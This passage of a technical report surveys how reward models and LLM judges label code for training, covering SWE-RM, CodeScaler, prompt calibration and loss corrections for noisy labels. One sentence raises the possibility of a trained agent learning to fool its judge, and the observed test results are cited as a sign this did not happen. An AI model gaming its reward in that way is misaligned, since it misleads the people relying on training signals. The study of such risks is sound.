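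Code without usable tests is the more important case for developers. Such code often has no label unless a judge provides one, and the judge must work from a written requirement. The STEP-KTODER experiment doesn't cover this case, but several others do, mostly with reward models trained on execution labels from other tasks.

### Reward models that learn from test results

*SWE-RM* describes a reward model for agents that fix issues in software repositories. The researchers collected about 100,000 records of agents at work and labelled each one by running the tests for the issue. They then trained a 30-billion-parameter model to read a record and the final patch and answer "yes" or "no" to whether the agent had resolved the issue. The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

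The scores differ somewhat from the judge labels discussed so far. The reward model runs nothing itself, but the record includes the output of commands that the agent ran, which may include the agent's own tests. A judge that reads only a function doesn't have this evidence.

The researchers then used the scores in reinforcement learning. Their best reward combined them with test results:

- a patch that passes the tests gets 1 plus its score
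- a patch that fails gets its score alone
- an unfinished attempt gets its score minus 0.5

Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a passing patch never gets a lower reward than a failing one. The reward model mainly ranks patches that have the same test result. For instance, if all 16 attempts at a task fail, tests alone give them equal rewards and the agent learns nothing, but the scores can still be higher for the attempts that came closest.

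With this combined reward, the agent solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, against 51.8% with tests alone. The gain of 3 points therefore came from adding a reward model to the tests, not from replacing them. With the reward model alone, the agent improved faster at first but levelled off at a lower score than with the combined reward. On four other benchmarks, the results in per cent were:

| Reward | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench mini | Terminal-Bench |
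|---|---|---|---|---|
| tests and reward model | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| reward model only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| poorly calibrated reward model only | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The good reward model was about as useful as the tests. The poor one, trained on only 5,000 records, was far worse than either. Repository tests are often faulty, which may partly explain why a reward model can match them here when GPT-5.4 mini could not match simple function tests.

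The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends a similar combination for code generation. It suggests using execution results wherever tests exist and keeping model preferences for secondary goals, ideally counting them only when the code works.

### Why picking the best answer isn't enough

A reward model can do well at choosing the best of many attempts, which is how developers often test it, and still fail as a reward in training. *SWE-RM* describes two early reward models, A and B, that raised the share of solved issues by 4.7 and 4.5 points when they chose among attempts. When the researchers used them as rewards, training went smoothly with A but collapsed with B.

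Choosing the best attempt depends only on which one scores highest, but training uses the scores of all of them. Suppose three of five patches are correct. One reward model gives the correct patches 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the faulty ones 0.5 and 0.2. Another gives the faulty patches the same scores but the correct ones 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1. Both models rank a correct patch first. But of the six possible pairs of a correct and a faulty patch, the first model scores the correct patch higher in five, and the second in only three.

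The *AUC* is the chance that a randomly chosen correct attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen faulty one. It is 0.83 for the first model and 0.5, the same as guessing, for the second. A's AUC was 0.095 higher than B's.

The researchers also measured *calibration*, which is how well the scores match real success rates. If the scores are well calibrated, about 90% of the patches that score around 0.9 will work. To measure the expected calibration error, they sorted the patches into ten score ranges, found the gap in each range between the average score and the share of patches that worked, and averaged the gaps, weighting each by the number of patches in its range. For example, if half of the patches score 0.9 but only 60% of those work, and the other half score 0.2 and 20% of those work, the error is 0.15. A's error was about a third of B's.

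A and B each trained on 20,000 records. A's came from several agents and datasets and had two successes for every failure, while B's came from one agent and one dataset and had four failures for every success. In a separate comparison, the researchers changed only the ratio of successes to failures. Going from two successes per failure to eight failures per success raised the calibration error from 0.080 to 0.349, while AUC fell only from 0.805 to 0.778. A reward model trained mostly on failures presumably predicts failure too often, which would make it strict.

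It is less clear that calibration itself made the difference in training, because A and B also differed in AUC and training data. The paper's mathematical argument that a calibrated reward model gives the right update on average can't hold in general. If half of all attempts succeed, a reward model that scores every attempt 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but gives the agent nothing to learn from. And because the training method subtracts the average reward of each group, a reward model that scores every attempt too low by the same amount would do no harm. For this kind of training, AUC seems the better explanation, especially AUC among attempts at the same task.

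Calibration should matter more for KTO, because the label itself decides whether a function's probability goes up or down. A rough calculation gives the STEP-KTODER judge, GPT-5.4 mini, an AUC of 0.73. This is the average of its accuracy on correct and on faulty code, which equals the AUC when a judge only gives pass or fail and ties count as half. The final SWE-RM model had AUCs between 0.75 and 0.78 on attempts by three different agents, so the judge doesn't look exceptionally poor at telling good code from bad, though the tasks differ too much for a close comparison. However, if a pass counts as a score of 1 and a fail as 0, GPT-5.4 mini's calibration error on the STEP-KTODER training mix is about 0.36, against 0.05 to 0.08 for SWE-RM.

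### Training without running tests

*CodeScaler* gives the strongest result for replacing tests entirely. Its reward model learned from pairs of programs that a Qwen model had written during an earlier round of reinforcement learning, with test results deciding which program in each pair was better. The researchers then trained new models on 24,000 programming problems, using either the tests or one of three reward models. The scores are averages over four benchmarks:

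| Source of reward | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| none (before training) | 24.96 | 31.79 |
| tests | 37.01 | 39.12 |
| SkyworkRM, a general reward model | 29.33 | 35.08 |
| AceCodeRM, an existing code reward model | 33.19 | 38.17 |
| CodeScaler | 38.56 | 43.35 |

Labels from the new reward model worked better than test labels, but labels from the two existing reward models worked worse, as GPT-5.4 mini's did in the STEP-KTODER experiment. Training with any of the three reward models still raised the average above its starting point.

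CodeScaler's success also depended on the quality of its own execution labels, so weak tests still do harm when they affect the code model only through a reward model. When the researchers trained a version on problems with automatically written tests, models that used it as their reward did worse on all three benchmarks compared. The largest drop was from 15.95 to 11.58, on problems from the contest site Codeforces. Training a version that counted programs as correct if they passed more than 70% of the tests also lowered the average slightly, from 38.56 to 37.94.

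A reward model of this kind can score programs for problems that have no tests. Adding 20,000 such problems nearly doubled the total and raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average from 38.56 to 39.60. The gain is modest for that much extra data, but tests could not have provided it.

Some developers already train agents for repository tasks on model judgments alone. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) asks a 72-billion-parameter model whether a new patch means the same as the human reference patch, and uses the probability of "yes" as the reward. The researchers chose this method because the need to run many isolated test environments had limited earlier work to about 10,000 tasks. The method still needs a reference patch, and it could undervalue a correct fix that takes a different approach.

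*Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning* (2025) also uses no reference patch. Its judge reasons about several patches together, without tests or a record of the agent's work. An agent trained on the judge's verdicts improved steadily in both reward and real test results. This is an encouraging sign, because if the agent had learned to fool the judge, its reward would have risen while its test results stayed flat or fell.

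Tests can also be a weak reward, which makes them easier to match. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on hard problems with several rewards. One was static checking, in which a program inspects the code for errors without running it or knowing what it should do. They report that static checking beat test results for three of the four models. For one of the three, Seed-Coder, scores under the two rewards differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on any benchmark. But for DiffuCoder, which refines a whole program repeatedly instead of writing it from left to right, the HumanEval score rose from 65.2% to 67.7% with static checking and fell to 59.1% with tests.

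A static checker can't tell whether a program solves the task, so this result is little evidence about the accuracy of test labels. The more likely explanation is that almost every attempt at a hard problem fails, so tests give nearly all of them the same reward. Ouyang and colleagues chose hard problems for this reason. In the STEP-KTODER data, by contrast, most of the problems are easy and most of the functions pass. Execution labels provide plenty of information there, and a judge that rejects half of the correct functions can do the most harm.

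## Reducing and correcting judge errors

When labels serve only for training, nobody reads the judge's explanations, so one remedy is to ask only for a verdict. This takes the fewest resources, and on average it makes judges reject correct code less often. Letting the judge reason before it answers also helps some judges. The other remedies, which take more resources, are to give the judge more evidence, check its verdict afterwards, improve the judge itself, or adjust the training loss for the errors that remain.

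### Showing the judge some results

Many written requirements include an example, such as "for `[4, 9, 7]`, return 7". Even without a test suite, a script can run the program on these examples and put the results in the judge's prompt. Farrag added these results to the explain-and-fix prompt, listing the returned value, the expected value, and whether they matched for each example.

False rejection fell by 1.5 percentage points (95% interval 0.4 to 2.7), and false acceptance by 0.5. On correct programs, 96 verdicts changed from fail to pass and 57 from pass to fail. On the adjudicated labels, false rejection fell by only 0.4 points, and the interval includes zero, so part of the apparent gain may have come from judges accepting programs that were actually defective. The results didn't help the two stronger models. Qwen 3.7 Plus showed no change, and false rejection by Claude Opus 5.5 rose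 by 2.4 points, or 1.3 points counting only answers that came through the same interface.

The small effect makes sense because a judge's objections usually concern a program's behaviour on inputs the examples don't cover. Candidate B keeps duplicates, but it also returns the right answer for `[4, 9, 7]`, which has none. Some requirements contain no examples, including 14 of the 40 in QuixBugs.

For the STEP-KTODER judge, the code of the functions that each function calls might be a more useful addition, though nobody has tested this.

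### Testing the judge's own fix

Jin and Chen proposed a filter that checks a rejection by running code. It applies when the judge fails a program and supplies a corrected version. A script runs both versions on the available tests and on extra inputs that GPT-4o writes from the requirement, then decides the label:

| Original program | Judge's fix | Final label | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| passes | passes, with the same outputs | pass | the fix to candidate A only adds an error message for text |
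| passes | fails | pass | the fix to A changes `> 1` to `>= 1`, which crashes on `[5]` |
| fails | passes | fail | the fix to B removes duplicates |
| fails | fails | judge tries again | the fix to B only adds an error message for text |

In the last case, the judge sees which tests failed and gets up to two more attempts. If those attempts don't resolve it, the judge's original verdict stands. The fail label also stands if the two versions return different outputs on a generated input.

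The filter cut false rejection by more than half on every benchmark in the original study, but by only about a third in Farrag's replication, where the rate fell from 12.5% to 8.6% across all the Python programs. The table gives false-rejection rates by benchmark, with the verdict-only prompt for comparison.

| Study and benchmark | Verdict only | Explain and fix | Explain and fix, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
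| Jin and Chen, HumanEval | 34.2% | 54.8% | 16.3% |
| Jin and Chen, MBPP | 52.9% | 69.0% | 28.9% |
| Jin and Chen, QuixBugs | 38.5% | 51.0% | 24.0% |
| Farrag, HumanEval | 5.5% | 8.8% | 6.1% |
| Farrag, MBPP | 11.8% | 18.0% | 12.5% |
| Farrag, QuixBugs | 10.1% | 15.5% | 9.7% |

The filter was clearly better than a verdict-only prompt with the older judges. With the newer ones, it only brought false rejection back to about the verdict-only rate, and it required writing a fix, generating inputs and running both programs. There seems to be little reason to use it with a recent judge for training labels.

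The absolute gain had to be smaller in the replication because the newer judges made far fewer false rejections. The smaller relative gain mostly reflects the benchmark's faulty labels. The six judges made 195 apparent false rejections of Python programs, and the filter reversed 62. In 82 of the others, the fix and the "correct" program returned different outputs on some generated input. Farrag checked those inputs against the requirement, which supported the fix in 57 cases and the original program in only 2, so most of the fail labels the filter kept in these cases were correct. Among programs without confirmed defects, the filter reversed 30 of 58 false rejections, or 52%, close to the original result on QuixBugs.

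The filter is more useful if it works without a trusted test suite, because a program that passes one already has an execution label and doesn't need a judge. It apparently does, since false rejection still fell to 8.6% when Farrag gave the filter only the requirement's own examples. Most reversals came from comparing the program with the fix on generated inputs, which doesn't require knowing the right output.

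The filter also lets more faulty programs through. In the replication, false acceptance rose from 0.8% to 1.2%. With the released tests, whose MBPP assertions never run, it rose to 1.5%. In the original study, the average on HumanEval rose from about 3.7% to 4.6%.

### Training the judge on test results

A team with plenty of tested code can use it to train a better judge, as SWE-RM did for software repositories. Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Aletheia*, studied which parts of such training matter. They had eight models write solutions to 4,903 competition problems in Python, C++ and Java, and ran the solutions on about 25 tests per problem. They then made lists of two to five programs in which exactly one passed every test, and used reinforcement learning to train judges to pick that program without running any code.

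The best version let the judge write up to about 16,000 tokens of reasoning during training. Guessing would be right about 32% of the time.

| Judge size | Clearly faulty alternatives | Nearly correct alternatives | Average of four test sets | Cost per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 49.6% | 40.7% | 44.4% | $7.81 |
| 7 billion | 74.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% | $15.10 |
| 14 billion | 88.0% | 66.8% | 80.5% | $36.99 |

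The clearly faulty programs pass at most half of their tests, and the nearly correct ones pass 70% to 90%. Even the largest judge picks a nearly correct program, or gives no usable answer, a third of the time. One of the other two test sets contains programs altered in ways known to mislead judges, and the 14-billion-parameter judge still scores 83.7% on it.

When trained with DPO on a fixed set of judgments instead of reinforcement learning, the largest judge averaged 73.9% and used about a fifth of the compute per step. The smallest judge, trained the same way, scored 21.1%, which is worse than guessing.

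These judges choose from lists that each contain one correct program, so they never have to decide whether a single program passes or fails, and their accuracy figures don't measure false rejection. A judge like this could choose the preferred program for DPO, as long as at least one candidate is correct. For KTO, developers would have to train it to judge single programs and then measure its false acceptance and false rejection rates.

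### Calibrating the judge's prompt

In *AutoRefine*, Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026) rewrite the judge's prompt without changing its weights. They work at Meta, where agents write many code changes that no test covers. Their method takes its labels from outcomes that occur anyway, such as whether a change's tests pass or whether developers merge or abandon it.

In each round, the judge labels a training set with the current prompt. Where its label disagrees with the recorded outcome, another language model reads the judge's reasoning and proposes edits to the prompt. Every new reason to fail a code change must come with a new reason to pass one, so that the judge doesn't drift towards rejecting everything. After at most five rounds, the versions of the prompt are compared on a separate set of code changes to choose which one to keep.

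The researchers tested two judges on 85 tasks with known test results. Both judges could see a reference patch. One scored each patch on five weighted checks, and the other gave a plain verdict.

| Judge | False rejection | False acceptance | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| five checks, before | 11% | 50% | 0.39 |
| five checks, after | 5% | 36% | 0.59 |
| plain verdict, before | 1% | 62% | 0.37 |
| plain verdict, after | 10% | 27% | 0.63 |

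$J$, which is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, rose considerably for both judges. Both were lenient before calibration, which made one of them stricter, so the method corrects whichever bias a judge has. Only 13 of the 85 patches were faulty, so the false-acceptance rates are very rough.

Calibration worked less well without the reference patch, because the judge's input didn't show what was wrong and no prompt can make up for missing information. Another model, which Shahidi and colleagues call the teacher, was given the judge's input plus the outcome, and could set a label aside if nothing in the code explained it. On a second set of 85 tasks, the teacher set aside 12 of the 13 failures and none of the 72 passes. Engineers did no better when two separate teams reviewed 25 failures that the teacher had set aside. One team identified only 2 of them as incorrect, and the other only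 3.

The teacher can also remove bad labels before training. In a test on merged and abandoned changes with a quarter of the labels deliberately reversed, the teacher cut the share of wrong labels from 25% to 20%. It set aside 13 of the 24 merged changes falsely marked as abandoned, but kept 19 of the 22 abandoned changes falsely marked as merged. It mainly removed false rejections, which are the more common error for most code judges.

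A judge's calibration can go out of date when the model it judges changes. After the agent at Meta changed, recalibrating its judge raised agreement with outcomes from 0.16 to 0.51 on 17 recent changes (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but lowered it from 0.50 to −0.02 on 16 older ones. A model in reinforcement learning also changes as it trains, so its judge would need repeated checks. STEP-KTODER avoids this problem by labelling a fixed set of programs once.

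### Correcting the loss for reversed pairs

If a team can't improve the judge any further, it can allow for the remaining errors in the training loss. For pairs, the usual assumption is that a share $\varepsilon$ of all preferences is reversed at random. Write $\mathcal{L}(w,l)$ for the DPO loss on a pair as labelled and $\mathcal{L}(l,w)$ for the loss with the two programs swapped. Conservative DPO, or cDPO, averages them:

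$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(w,l) + \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(l,w)$$

This keeps the model from becoming too sure of any label, but on average it doesn't equal the loss that correct labels would give. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, introduced a version that does, called rDPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(w,l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

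To see why, suppose $w$ really is better. The label is right with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and reversed with probability $\varepsilon$. When we average the loss over both cases, the terms in $\mathcal{L}(l,w)$ cancel, and $\mathcal{L}(w,l)$ is multiplied by $\big((1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2\big)/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which equals 1.

The method requires a value for $\varepsilon$ and assumes it is the same for every pair. It needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as much data as DPO with clean labels. If we assume 22% of the strict judge's pairs are reversed, as in the earlier rough comparison, that is 3.2 times as much.

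Chowdhury and colleagues trained a model to write positive film reviews with 40% of the preferences reversed. After 1,000 updates, the average reward was 0.99 with rDPO, 0.88 with DPO and 0.83 with cDPO.

The advantage disappeared in a later comparison. Nishimori and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on two sets of chat preferences and gave rDPO the true share of reversed pairs. The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer, averaged over ten random seeds.

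| Loss | Anthropic HH, 20% reversed | Anthropic HH, 40% reversed | UltraFeedback, 20% reversed | UltraFeedback, 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8% | 79.6% | 58.3% | 55.5% |
| cDPO | 80.8% | 79.7% | 56.8% | 54.4% |
| rDPO | 81.6% | 79.7% | 58.1% | 55.2% |
| sigmoid | 84.4% | 82.1% | 63.5% | 60.7% |

Neither cDPO nor rDPO did meaningfully better than plain DPO. The seeds affected only how the trained models generated their answers, so the averages don't measure variation between training runs. But the same pattern appears on both datasets.

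The size of the updates may explain this. Chowdhury and colleagues show that DPO's weight on each pair, ignoring the factor $\beta$, falls by $\varepsilon$ under cDPO and rises by $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ under rDPO. At the start of training, with 40% of pairs reversed, the weights are 0.5 for DPO, 0.1 for cDPO and 2.5 for rDPO. Each loss gives every pair the same weight at this point, whether its label is right or wrong, so the three losses initially differ only in how far they move the model. In a short training run, this may account for most of the difference between them.

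The sigmoid loss in the last row is symmetric, which means that its values for the right and wrong labels add up to a constant $K$. If $\ell(z)$ is the loss for the right label and $\ell(-z)$ for the wrong one, the average with reversed labels is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-z) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) + \varepsilon K$$

The noise scales down the loss and adds a constant, so the best model stays the same, and the method doesn't require knowing $\varepsilon$. However, the sigmoid loss also beat DPO by 3 points on UltraFeedback when the researchers reversed no labels, so tolerance of added noise doesn't explain all of its advantage.

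### Deciding which pairs are wrong

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) tries to identify bad pairs during training. After a warm-up with ordinary DPO, the method compares the gap between a pair's log-ratios with the gaps in recent pairs. An unusually large gap in favour of the labelled winner suggests that the label is right, one in the other direction suggests that it is reversed, and a gap near the recent average suggests a tie. The method uses this evidence to set the weights in a mix of the DPO loss, the reversed DPO loss and a loss that discourages any large gap.

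Over 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, models trained this way won 60.5% of comparisons against models trained with DPO, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method. Reversing labels helped most. Removing that option lowered the average win rate over four benchmarks from 59.0% to 51.6%, while removing the tie option lowered it only to 57.6%.

Ties could matter more for code judges, since many of a strict judge's pairs contain two correct programs. But Cho and colleagues tested only chat data, mostly with a reward model deciding the winner. Their method uses the model being trained to detect bad labels, and they warn that it may fail when that model and its frozen copy share errors. If a judge always fails correct programs in one style, the model may learn to avoid that style during the warm-up, and the method will then treat the judge's labels as correct.

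### Correcting single labels

KTO with unit weights already has a symmetric loss, but symmetry isn't enough when a judge's two error rates differ. According to *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015), no useful loss is immune to unequal error rates at every level of noise, so the correction has to use the rates.

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, worked out how. Let $a$ be the false-rejection rate and $b$ the false-acceptance rate, and let $\ell_{\text{pass}}$ and $\ell_{\text{fail}}$ be the ordinary losses for a function with each label. The corrected losses are

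$$\tilde\ell_{\text{pass}} = \frac{(1-b)\,\ell_{\text{pass}} - a\,\ell_{\text{fail}}}{1-a-b} \qquad\qquad \tilde\ell_{\text{fail}} = \frac{(1-a)\,\ell_{\text{fail}} - b\,\ell_{\text{pass}}}{1-a-b}$$

On average over the judge's errors, these equal the losses that correct labels would give. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, the formula has the same form as rDPO. For the STEP-KTODER judge, $a = 0.478$ and $b = 0.059$, so the divisor is 0.463 and

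$$\tilde\ell_{\text{pass}} = 2.03\,\ell_{\text{pass}} - 1.03\,\ell_{\text{fail}} \qquad\qquad \tilde\ell_{\text{fail}} = 1.13\,\ell_{\text{fail}} - 0.13\,\ell_{\text{pass}}$$

In KTO with unit weights, flipping a label reverses the sign of its gradient, so the correction multiplies the gradient from every pass label by 3.06 and from every fail label by 1.25. Natarajan and colleagues also propose a simpler method that only reweights the two labels, and with these error rates it gives the same ratio, about 2.4 to 1. STEP-KTODER already has separate weights for desirable and undesirable functions, so a developer could apply the correction by changing two settings.

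The average push on a correct function is now $0.522 \times 3.06 - 0.478 \times 1.25$, or +1, up from +0.044, and the average push on a faulty one is −1, down from −0.882.

The correction also increases variance. The judge still fails 48% of correct functions, and each of those now gets a downward push of 1.25 instead of 1. For a single correct function, the standard deviation of the push rises from 1.0 to 2.2. The correction still helps greatly when there are many similar functions, because it cuts the number needed for the average push to reach twice its standard error from about 2,000 to about 19. But for a kind of function that appears only two or three times, the direction of the push is still largely due to chance.

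The correction also assumes that the judge is equally likely to reject any correct function. In the earlier invented example, the judge rejects 76% of the correct functions that call others and 20% of the rest. The corrected weights give an average push of −0.22 on functions that call others and +2.20 on the rest. This is better than the −0.52 and +0.60 from unit weights, but the model still learns to avoid helper functions. With the corrected weights, the average push on a given kind of correct function is positive as long as the judge rejects less than 71% of those functions, compared with 50% for unit weights.

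*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) covers error rates that vary between examples, but a team using this approach would have to know the rate for each example. Measuring an error rate for each of a few broad kinds of function is more realistic.

Nechnech and colleagues didn't try a correction of this kind, so its effect on a trained code model is unknown. The disappointing results for rDPO are a reason for caution, though they come from training on preference pairs. With KTO, the correction mostly removes a downward push that doesn't occur in training on pairs.

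### A procedure for partly tested data

A team that has judge labels for 10,000 functions but can write tests for only 1,400 of them should choose the 1,400 at random if it can. Functions that are easy to test are often easy to judge too, so the judge's error rate measured on them may be lower than its error rate on the rest.

If 1,000 of the tested functions pass and 400 fail, and the judge rejects 478 of the correct ones and accepts 24 of the faulty ones, then $a$ is 47.8%, $b$ is 6.0% and the divisor is 0.462. With samples of this size, $a$ is accurate to within about 3 percentage points and $b$ to within about 2. With a tenth as many functions, the margins would be about 10 and 7 points, too wide for a useful correction.

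For the tested functions, the team should simply use the execution labels. For the other 8,600, it can estimate how many are correct from the share $q$ that the judge passes:

$$\text{share correct} = \frac{q-b}{1-a-b}$$

If the judge passes 39% of samples, about 71% of all samples are correct, as in the STEP-KTODER training data, and most of the fail labels are wrong. If it passes only 20%, about 30% of all samples are correct, and roughly 80% of the pass labels and 80% of the fail labels are right. The same judge can therefore be much more useful on harder tasks.

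Next, the team should measure $a$ and $b$ separately for broad kinds of function, such as those that call other functions, those that work on strings and those in each programming language. These rates mainly determine what to do with the remaining judge labels. The thresholds here are rules of thumb based on the calculations above, not experimental results.

| Error rates on the tested functions | Judge labels on the other functions |
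|---|---|
| both below about 10% for every common kind | use unchanged |
| higher, but similar for every common kind | correct with the two weights |
| much higher for one kind | mask that kind, correct the rest |
| divisor below about 0.2, or too few tests to tell | discard |

At the newer judges' adjudicated rates of 3.7% and 1.0%, the corrected weights would be 1.08 and 1.02, so correcting would change almost nothing.

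Masking a label means leaving the function out of the step loss. If whole-program tests still supply the outcome labels, masking the fail labels may be enough, since most pass labels are right. The team should also mask fail labels on functions in programs that pass their tests, unless it has confirmed the faults. With a strict judge, most of those labels are wrong.

The threshold for discarding is based on how many extra labels a small divisor requires. The error bound that Natarajan and colleagues derive grows as the divisor shrinks, and offsetting that growth takes roughly one over the divisor squared times as many labels. With a divisor of 0.462, the 8,600 judge labels are equivalent to about 1,800 clean ones, slightly more than the team got from its tests. With a divisor of 0.2, they would be equivalent to about 340, and any unevenness in the judge's errors could easily outweigh the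 benefit of so few labels.

Before using the corrected labels on all the data, the team can test them on the 1,400 tested functions by training one small model on the execution labels and another on the corrected judge labels, then comparing both with a model trained without step labels. If the model trained on corrected labels does no better than the one trained without step labels, adding more corrected labels is unlikely to help.
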